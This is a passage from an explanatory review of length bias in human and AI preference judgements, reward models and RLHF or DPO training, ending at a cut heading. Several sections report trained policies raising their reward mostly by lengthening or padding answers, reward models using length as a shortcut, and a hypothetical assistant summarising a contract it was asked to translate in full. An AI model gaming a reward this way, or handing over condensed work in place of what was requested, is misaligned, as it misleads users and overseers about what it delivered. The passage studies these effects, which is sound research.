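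*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a way to account for the next turn. Simulated users reply to the assistant's question, and the preference depends on whether the final answer is the one they expected. If asking a question and answering directly work equally well, the direct answer is preferred, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions. Researchers could judge the contract summary the same way, by whether the user ends up with the full translation. The same rule for ties would favour an assistant that translated the whole contract straight away over one that summarised it first.

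## What raters rewarded when the task was to summarise

In OpenAI's early experiments, raters preferred summaries that covered more of the source, even though summaries are meant to be short and a preference for brevity should show most clearly when people compare them. A model trained on the raters' choices wrote longer summaries than people did.

### Raters who liked copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Freelance raters read a text with four summaries and picked the best one. Each of the main models learned from 60,000 of these choices. The researchers asked raters to look for a useful, accurate summary that made sense on its own, and to mark down summaries for including information that wasn't in the text. The instructions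 didn't mention copying.

The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though it usually skipped greetings and other preambles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they slightly preferred the simpler method of copying the first three sentences, which beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

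These results worried Ziegler and colleagues, who judged summaries differently from their raters. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 46%). Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

Copying makes it easy to be accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 copied summaries of Reddit posts were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Raters can also quickly check whether a summary was copied, and the researchers suspected that some used this as a shortcut instead of judging the summary as a whole.

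Length can't explain much about raters' choices between the model's own summaries, because all the ones they saw were between 55 and 75 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). But the human-written summaries could be shorter. In one randomly chosen example, about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the human summary has 27 words and the copying model's has 50. Some of the apparent preference for copying may therefore have been a preference for longer summaries.

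### A second attempt with trained raters

OpenAI's next project tried to bring raters and researchers closer together. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". They kept only posts whose summary had 24 to 48 tokens, roughly 18 to 36 words, to limit the effect of length on quality. After this and other filters, 123,169 posts remained. They first used these posts for supervised fine-tuning.

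Raters compared pairs of summaries. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The researchers explained their own choices on practice examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest raters. They paid raters by the hour but required a minimum speed.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, the estimated agreement between raters and researchers was also 73%. Chance agreement is 50% when choosing between two summaries, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

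The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the qualities near the top. Raters therefore had an explicit reason to reward brevity, but four qualities came before it.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on about 65,000 comparisons, then used it to train the policy through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the larger policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own about 70% of the time. The policy had also learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit authors did. The researchers attribute this to the raters, who tended to prefer longer summaries within the 48-token limit.

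### How much of the preference was for length

To estimate how the policy would have done at equal length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to their comparisons. It resembles Chatbot Arena's later style-controlled ranking, but uses the ratio of the two lengths and has no formatting terms:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ × log(length of A / length of B))

Here γ is the weight on length, and setting the two lengths equal leaves only the difference in strength.

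In an invented example, the policy's strength is 0.62 above that of the Reddit authors, γ is 0.8, and the policy writes 40 tokens where the authors write 30. The logarithm of 40/30 is 0.29, which multiplied by γ adds 0.23 for length. The total of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, and 0.62 alone corresponds to 65%. The actual correction for length also lowered the policy's win rate by about five points, to about 65%.

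Length also explained about a third of the gap between this policy and a supervised model of the same size, but the policy still did better at every length the researchers examined.

The correction for length may remove too much. When a summary has room for only 36 words, a few more can add something the reader needs. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policy beat the supervised model on all four, with the largest improvement in coverage, and models with better coverage tended to have better overall scores. Raters' preference for content therefore probably explains some of the five points that the regression attributes to length.

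The same approach helps explain why raters in 2019 liked copied news sentences so much. In the 2020 project, raters gave the first three sentences of a news article an average score of 6.23 for overall quality and the human-written summary 5.54. But the copied sentences were about 50% longer, averaging 475 characters compared with 314. A regression predicted that the copied sentences would score 5.68 at the shorter length, which removes about four fifths of the gap.

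Stiennon and colleagues also read 20 cases in which the copied sentences had beaten the human summary by at least three points. The human summary left out a key point in 13 of them and included information missing from the article in 10, so the raters' choices were more reasonable than they had looked. News sites had probably written these summaries as highlights for readers who could already see the headline. On Reddit posts, where the trained raters compared summaries with the posters' own, simple copying did poorly.

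### Improvements that shorten a summary

Raters in the 2020 project also improved existing summaries by making small edits. Other raters then chose between the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the same pairs.

| Effect of the edit | People preferred the edit | Reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 66.0% |
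| Longer summary | 88.6% | 89.2% |

The paper's main text gives a slightly lower figure, 62.6%, for the reward model on shorter summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version about three times in four. By either figure, the reward model did so noticeably less often. It matched people almost exactly when the improvement added words. The reward model had therefore learned a stronger length bias than the raters showed on these edits.

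The overall average of 85.6% for people implies that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so good short edits were relatively scarce in this test. This makes sense if most summaries of at most 48 tokens had left out something useful.

The researchers also tested pure padding by giving reward models two summaries of a post, one being its title and the other the same title written twice. The large reward model scored the repeated title higher in about 42% of cases, and a smaller one did so in about 15%.

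### Too short is worse than too long

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) used 5,000 of the public OpenAI comparisons to rank the traits that went with winning. They labelled each summary with traits such as "clear", "contains invented facts" or "in the shortest quarter by number of characters". When one summary beat another, they counted each trait found only in the winner as beating each trait found only in the loser.

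A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gave each trait a strength. The strongest trait was serving the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice. The longest quarter of summaries had a strength of 0.0335, the next longest 0.0320 and the shortest 0.0139. In this version of the model, a trait's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so the longest quarter beats the shortest 71% of the time but the next longest only 51% of the time.

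Raters seem to have penalised very short summaries but cared little about extra length beyond a certain point. The tournament can't show that shortness itself was the reason, because a summary wins or loses as a whole. Hu and colleagues found that the shortest summaries also tended to cover the least of the post. For news articles, the preference for longer summaries was clearer.

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler measure on the Reddit data: the share of pairs in which people preferred the longer summary minus the share in which they preferred the shorter one. The result was 0.257, so people chose the longer summary about 63% of the time. Matching the post's purpose scored 0.596 on the same measure.

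They then asked language models to write five summaries of each post, one for each score from 1 to 5. The same measure, now comparing length with intended score, was 0.904 for Gemini 1.5, 0.976 for GPT-4o and 0.995 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models nearly always wrote longer summaries for higher intended scores, whereas people had only a moderate preference for length.

The models' emphasis on length differs from human preferences in degree, although Oh and colleagues describe it as contrary to them. In a small follow-up with 30 posts, most annotators preferred the higher-scored summary in 72% of GPT-4o's pairs, and that summary was nearly always the longer one. The lower-scored summaries were worse by design, so this result doesn't show that annotators chose the longer ones for their length.

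Annotators sometimes preferred the shorter summary. For a post asking for advice about a $500 gas bill from an old college house, they chose a 61-word summary over a 93-word one that also mentioned that the writer was new to Reddit. From such cases, the researchers concluded that people favour the shorter summary when the gap in length and detail is large. But they looked only at cases in which people rejected the higher-scored summary, so the examples can't show how common this preference is.

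### Expert readers of longer summaries

Most of these summaries would fit in a text message, but in *NEXUSSUM* (Kim and Kim, 2025), three experts on Korean television drama read much longer ones, covering three series. One method used a single prompt to request a 600-word summary from a language model, but the results averaged only 219 words. The paper's own system, NexusSum, turned dialogue into prose, summarised the script in sections and then compressed the result, producing summaries that averaged 609 words. A third version rewrote these in a more fluent style and cut them to 234 words.

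| Average score out of 5 | Single prompt, 219 words | NexusSum, 609 words | Rewritten NexusSum, 234 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key events | 3.50 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Flow and context | 2.83 | 3.34 | 3.00 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Readability | 4.17 | 2.17 | 3.67 |

The experts thought the 609-word summaries covered the key events better but were much harder to read. The rewritten version scored the same on key events at little more than a third of the length. A short summary can therefore satisfy expert readers if the writer chooses the content well.

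These scores cover only three series, with two or three experts for each summary, so small differences mean little. The methods also differed in more than length, so NexusSum's stiff prose may have hurt its readability more than its word count did. The experts didn't say which summary they preferred overall, which is the judgement needed to train a reward model.

The prompt for the 219-word summaries had asked for nearly three times that length. On film scripts, summaries from a single prompt averaged 453 words when the prompt asked for 600 and 592 when it asked for 1,500. Models can fall well short of a requested length, but we can't tell from these results whether raters' preferences contributed to this.

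### Cutting because it is easy

People can show what they want more directly by editing a summary than by choosing between two. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked people to adapt GPT-4o's summaries of ten Wikipedia articles, either for a children's television programme or for busy managers. Many deleted sentences and rephrased little or nothing.

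For the children's programme, the edited summaries averaged 88 tokens. GPT-4o, playing a human editor on the same kind of task, averaged 157. At first sight this looks like a human preference for brevity that the comparisons missed.

Gröner and Chiou think that people mostly made the smallest change that was good enough. Deleting a sentence is easier than rewriting it, and the instructions told participants not to take too long. The managers' version also had to be short enough to read in under 30 seconds. OpenAI's raters, who were paid hourly and edited much shorter summaries, usually made them longer.

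Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers kept 30, excluding those who finished in under five minutes and those who left the first summary unchanged. This slants the sample, because the main results would leave out anyone who was happy with GPT-4o's first summary at its original length.

The study also tested software designed to learn each person's style from their edits. In one case it correctly recorded that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but its later summaries didn't get shorter. The note included no lengths, so the model had no target.

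### From Reddit posts to other text

Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained models on one other kind of material, news articles, and the task was still to summarise. Those tests don't show whether training on summaries could teach an assistant to condense text that a user wants in full.

Some of the shortness of the Reddit summaries carried over to news. The larger supervised model's news summaries averaged 127 characters and those of the policy trained on raters' choices averaged 175, compared with 314 for human-written ones. The supervised model had learned only by imitating short Reddit summaries, so the shortness more likely came from imitation than from raters' choices. Training on those choices made the summaries longer, and raters would probably have welcomed still longer ones. Among the policy's news summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a 0.87-point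 rise in overall quality.

These results don't show that an assistant would summarise a contract when asked to translate it. The prompts for both Reddit posts and news articles ended with "TL;DR:" as the cue to summarise, and the researchers didn't ask the model to translate or reproduce a document. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical assistants, one with summary comparisons in its data and one without, then ask both for complete translations. If the assistant trained with summary comparisons left more out, the habit of shortening would have spread beyond summarising.

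## Whether AI judges share the human preference on length

Language models now make many of the comparisons that human raters used to make, largely because they cost less. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wachi and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of a GPT-4 verdict at about $0.05, roughly a fifteenth of the price of a human one. Developers can train a reward model on an AI judge's choices as they would on a human rater's, so the assistant can also learn the judge's preferences on length.

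AI judges mostly agree with people that a full answer is better than a brief one. They differ more over padding, which several older judges rewarded and the newest ones penalise.

### GPT-4 against human choices

Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs from HH-RLHF, where people choose the longer reply only slightly more often. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply, and much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured verbosity bias as the difference between two rates of disagreement:

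bias = P(judge disagrees, if the person chose the shorter reply) − P(judge disagrees, if the person chose the longer reply)

GPT-4 scored 0.328, so it disagreed with the person about 33 percentage points more often when the person had chosen the shorter reply than when they had chosen the longer one. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

These scores may overstate the bias. HH-RLHF has only one human choice per pair, and some of those choices are mistakes. If longer replies are usually better, more of the mistakes will favour the shorter reply, and even a good judge would disagree with them. In PARIKSHA, which had three raters per pair, people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did, though its languages and tasks also differed from those in HH-RLHF.

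An AI judge's preference on length may also depend on the task. Saito and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 scored shorter summaries higher for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it graded one summary at a time.

### Padded answers and truncated ones

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers designed to separate length from quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions and expanded each answer with filler that added no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. Judges could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. A judge's score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a negative score means the judge favoured the shorter answer more often.

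| Judge | Basic prompt | Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | Prompt with reasoning and scoring criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be due to chance. Its score also turned positive when the prompt asked for reasoning, as did GPT-4o's. Claude's preference for shorter answers was therefore found under one prompt and may not be a stable trait of the model.

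People preferred the shorter text more strongly in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment with lengthened answers, where the majority verdicts would score −0.33 on Soumik's scale. This is only a rough comparison, because the texts were different and the researchers had removed ties.

In Soumik's pairs, Gemini's attempted expansion was sometimes shorter than the original, apparently in 16 of the 50 cases. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those cases a vote for the longer answer was a vote for the original text, not the filler.

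A second test used 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words. Soumik cut each one off at the end of a sentence, leaving 182 words on average. With the basic prompt, every judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs, so even judges that didn't reward filler penalised missing content. This was probably an easy test, because a truncated answer breaks off before it has covered the question. A judge might be less likely to detect omissions in a fluent 182-word summary with a proper ending.

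### Newer judges penalise padding

Soumik ran these tests in the spring of 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) covers more recent judges, comparing five models from 2026 with two older ones. The test uses 500 questions in mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers of similar length, one clear and one muddled, and then padded one of them with redundant phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "it can be firmly concluded".

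The table shows how much padding changed an answer's share of the verdicts, in percentage points.

| Judge | Clear answer padded | Muddled answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +13 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose both the clear and the muddled answer more often when they were padded, whereas all five 2026 judges chose the clear answer less often after padding. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, chose it in 94% of pairs before the padding and 75% afterwards. The muddled answer already lost nearly every time with the 2026 judges, so padding could hardly lower its share of wins, but it didn't raise it either.

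Lukassen and colleagues count the penalty as a bias because the prompt told judges to ignore length. But padding also makes an answer less clear, and the two answers differed mainly in clarity, so a judge that ignored length might still have marked the padded answer down. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed more than they intended. The new judges lean the same way as the raters in Bharadwaj's experiment, but nobody has collected human verdicts on these 500 pairs, so we can't tell whether the judges penalise padding more than people would.

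Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. These cost far less to run and mostly reacted less to padding. But in about a fifth of the cases where padding the clear answer didn't change the verdict, the probability still moved by more than 0.10. If a developer used that probability as a reward, the shift would affect training even though the verdict stayed the same.

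Another large comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (2026), reports verbosity bias of at most 0.010 for all 21 judges it checked on MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions. That figure can't be compared directly with Soumik's scores, which come from specially padded pairs, but it also suggests that a strong preference for length is no longer typical.

### More words or more information

Why would a judge favour longer answers at all? Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (a different team from the one behind *DecipherPref*), propose that an answer's quality in the eyes of a judge rises with the sum of two things:

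quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about the answer remains once the question is known. Longer answers usually have more information mass, but repeating a sentence adds none.

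Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer 805 instructions in various styles. GPT-4 then compared each version with its own ordinary answers, so a style that made no difference would win 50% of the time. Pasting the same answer three times in a row made it longer but brought the win rate below 50%, as did filling the answer with broad, unrelated detail.

Adding or removing useful content had a large effect. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers prompted to be brief and include only the most crucial points won 16% of the time, while comprehensive answers won 66%. Twenty-five people from the technology industry judged the same answers, and their results were close to GPT-4's but slightly lower for both types. They chose the brief answers 11% of the time and the comprehensive ones 62%.

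Answers reduced to their crucial points won only about one in nine comparisons judged by humans. This is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that raters like summaries, because these answers resemble summaries much more than the tightened sentences in Bharadwaj's experiment do.

GPT-4 preferred longer answers only up to a point. In another test, Hu and colleagues asked for answers within set length ranges. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time against the ordinary ones, and the win rate rose to 71% at 708 words. At 913 words it fell to 67%, which the researchers attributed to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency.

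That explanation shows a weakness in the theory. Whenever a long answer loses, one can say that its desirability fell, and the researchers have no separate measure of desirability to check this. The experiments still show that GPT-4 didn't judge answers by length alone.

### Estimating the verdict at equal length

A judge that favours long answers can distort a ranking of models. AlpacaEval is an automatic ranking in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

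Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, works much like Chatbot Arena's style control. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The model term represents the model's quality compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The number φ is the weight on length. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less.

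After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the probabilities. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions.

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, a φ of 0.8 and, for simplicity, an instruction term of zero, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Length adds 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the total is 0.21 and the model has a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. The regression therefore attributes the model's slight apparent lead over the baseline to length.

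With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's, which relies on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that fell the most were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues note that this would make sense if the developers of those models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

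### Credit for useful detail

As with the similar correction for OpenAI's Reddit summaries, setting the length term to zero can remove credit for useful detail as well as for padding. Hu and colleagues make this objection with the answers that their human participants judged:

| Style of answer | People | GPT-4, uncorrected | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
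| Comprehensive | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

In both rows the correction moved GPT-4's win rate further from the human one. For brief answers it more than tripled the gap.

The method of Dubois and colleagues is meant to estimate which answer the judge would prefer if both were the same length, rather than which of the two actual answers people prefer. They remove the effect of length so that the result reflects the quality of the model. The adjusted scores match Chatbot Arena more closely, which suggests that the method works for ranking models. They acknowledge that it assumes one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long.

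That assumption is hard to defend when an answer is short because it leaves things out. The regression also has to extrapolate if nearly all of a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, since there are few verdicts at equal length to learn from. The corrected figure then describes answers that the model never wrote.

The correction can even favour incomplete answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of φ lowered this only to 12.2%.

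Hu and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length instead. GPT-4 then gave the brief answers a win rate of 28%, and people gave them 30%. This method also doesn't penalise an answer for leaving out what a fuller one would have included. The 19-word summary of the landlord's notice would be compared with another text of about 19 words, which would probably also leave out the plumber and the exact hours.

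## How training enlarges a small length preference

Raters choose the longer of two answers only slightly more often than the shorter one, but training an assistant on their choices can double the length of its answers. A reward model may rely on length more than the raters did, and reinforcement learning may then make answers much longer for a small gain in score. By the same process, a slight preference for short answers could shorten them just as much.

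### Why reward models rely on length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote a good reply and a deliberately unhelpful one, and the good reply counts as preferred without any human choosing between them.

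The researchers then scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between score and length, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise exactly in step.

| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Choices the reward model predicted correctly | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
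| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The labels favour longer answers only mildly, but the reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. Both can be true because a correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, not how many points each extra word adds. A reward model that had learned only a 52% preference for longer answers would give every answer nearly the same score, but the correlation between its scores and length would still be 1. A high correlation is therefore a sign that the reward model has learned little else. On WebGPT, where the correlation was highest, the reward model predicted the preferred answer only about six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer one.

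The reward model would learn length before, say, accuracy because almost every pair of answers differs in length, whereas any particular mistake is rare. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs and choose the longer answer in 557, the same rate as in WebGPT. In ten of the pairs, one answer contains a wrong date, and raters always reject that answer. Labels that raise the score for length outnumber those that lower it by 114, but only ten labels provide evidence about dates. To learn from those ten, the model must also be able to distinguish the right date from the wrong one, while it can detect length whatever the text means. Random disagreement among raters makes this worse because it can easily obscure a pattern with ten examples but mostly averages out over 1,000.

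Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they followed individual pairs through five rounds of training. For most pairs, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the gap grew large, the longer answer usually had the higher score. In most of the model's confident mistakes, the shorter answer was labelled better but the model scored the longer one higher.

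The imbalance in the labels can't be the only cause, because a correlation of 0.62 remained on RLCD even after the researchers balanced the data by length. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion, though both are small by current standards.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, saw the same pattern with HH-RLHF, where the chosen reply is on average only about three words longer than the rejected one. They trained a reward model on that dataset and had it score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model. The longer answers tended to score higher. They describe length as a shortcut that ordinary testing may not reveal, because it also works on test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. It fails later, when the policy starts to write answers unlike any in the dataset.

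### Longer answers for a higher score

Singhal and colleagues next used each reward model to train a policy, starting from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model and setting the KL penalty weight to 0.04. They also trained policies with DPO.

| Dataset | Tokens before training | After reinforcement learning | After DPO | Share of the reinforcement learning reward gain unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
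| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 248 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 | 27% |

To get the last column, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

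The 2% figure is shaky, because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. When the researchers tripled the KL weight, answers on WebGPT averaged only 120 tokens, which made the comparison fairer. The share of the gain unrelated to length was still only 15%. On Stack, about half of the gain was unrelated to length, possibly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

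Longer answers were sometimes better. Before training, when asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options in a long paragraph. A user would be right to prefer the second answer, but the reward model may have scored it higher because of the long paragraph.

To find out how much of the benefit needed a learned reward at all, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

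reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when an answer matches the target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT, and falls as answers get shorter or longer than that. AI judges compared answers from the trained models with those from the starting model. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone won 56% of the time, and the one trained with the reward model won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

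Simulated raters built on OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier judged the comparison, and no people checked it. Judges of that generation often favoured long answers, so the comparison may not show that the policy learned nothing of value from the reward models beyond length.

But the judges can't have gone by length alone. The policy trained on length wrote only 118 tokens on average. The researchers also took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, which averaged 141 tokens, and these won 48% of the time. Training for length without a KL penalty produced answers of 167 tokens, which won 53% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, which the starting model would rarely write, and so pushed it towards more descriptive text. If so, training for slightly more length also improved the content.

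### DPO and more recent models

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that answers also grow longer under DPO beyond these three datasets, on two sets of human feedback and over a range of training settings. It links this growth to DPO shifting probability onto answers unlike those in the training pairs.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds another reason in the mathematics of DPO. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so a long answer usually has a much lower probability than a short one. When the chosen answer is the less probable of the two, as it often is when it is longer, DPO tends to raise its probability. Pairs that differ greatly in length therefore have an outsized effect on training, and the model can fail to learn other preferences in the data.

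In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert gives an example from the open Tülu 3 70B model. Before preference training, the model explained RLHF in four paragraphs totalling under 300 words. Afterwards, it gave similar information in well over 400 words, with a numbered list and sections on applications and challenges. The answer grew even though the developers had used a form of DPO that controls for length. Lambert attributes this to training that matches the average preference of many raters, and says that people who evaluate answers quickly may find longer ones more thorough or trustworthy.

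Preference training doesn't always make a model long-winded. Lambert describes the Llama 3 Instruct models as more succinct than others of their time, and they did extremely well on Chatbot Arena.

But large increases still occur. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a recent reward model on prompts from Arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding questions judged by an AI, its answers doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

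Most of those extra tokens were probably unnecessary. When the researchers discounted the reward for long answers, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

The reward model may not cause all of the growth. Li, Lou and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's loss function has a built-in length bias. Training could then change the length of a policy's answers even if the reward were neutral about length.

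### How 52% can become 100 tokens

Suppose two answers differ only in length, one being 50 tokens longer, and raters prefer the longer one 52% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap between them is ln(0.52 ÷ 0.48), or 0.08, which averages 0.0016 per extra token.

Now suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt vary in length along a normal curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β the weight on the penalty. If the score rises by a for every token, an answer of length L has a probability proportional to:

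e^(−(L − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(aL ÷ β)

Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal curve with the same spread and a new mean:

new mean = μ + aσ² ÷ β

If a is 0.0016, σ is 50 and β is 0.04 (the weight Singhal and colleagues used), the shift is 0.0016 × 2,500 ÷ 0.04 = 100 tokens.

Training makes answers much longer for a very small improvement in score. Only about one in 44 of the starting model's answers would have been as long as the new average, yet an answer 100 tokens longer scores just 0.16 higher, so raters would prefer it about 54% of the time. The policy shifts this far because training divides the score by β. This turns a gap of 0.16 into 4, which multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e⁴, or about 55.

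The effect is symmetric, so if raters instead preferred the shorter answer 52% of the time, a would be −0.0016 and the average answer would shrink by 100 tokens.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and the score keeps changing at the same rate however long the answer gets. In PARIKSHA, the preference for longer answers weakened once the gap passed 100 words, which would slow the growth.
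- Nothing else that affects the score is related to length.
- Lengths follow a normal curve. This can't be quite right, since an answer that averages 80 tokens cannot lose 100.
- Training continues until it reaches the best policy. Real runs usually stop earlier.

The shift is also very sensitive to σ, the variation among answers to one prompt rather than across all prompts. Halving σ from 50 to 25 cuts the shift to 25 tokens, and doubling it to 100 raises the shift to 400.

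Singhal and colleagues' runs allow a rough check of the formula. On WebGPT, the score rose by 0.82 over 130 extra tokens, or about 0.006 per token, nearly four times the rate in the example. Tripling β should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell further, from 130 tokens to 20, but on the other two datasets the average length barely changed. The formula is more useful for showing why small preferences matter than for predicting the length of a real model's answers.

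*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses similar mathematics to trace how raters' state while judging could affect a trained policy. If tiredness made raters slightly more likely to choose short answers, for example, the reward model could learn that preference and optimisation could enlarge it. The size of any such effect in real systems is unknown.

Strong optimisation can even reverse a preference, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows in an analysis that also applies to traits other than flattery. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and all of these score 0.5. Of the short ones, 95% score 0 and 5% score 2, so short answers average only 0.1. With β at 1, the best policy writes long answers 56% of the time. Lowering β to 0.25 strengthens the optimisation, and the best policy then writes short answers 95% of the time, almost all of them the rare high-scoring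 kind. A higher average score for long answers is therefore not enough to predict which way a policy will move.

### Reward models that mark down long answers

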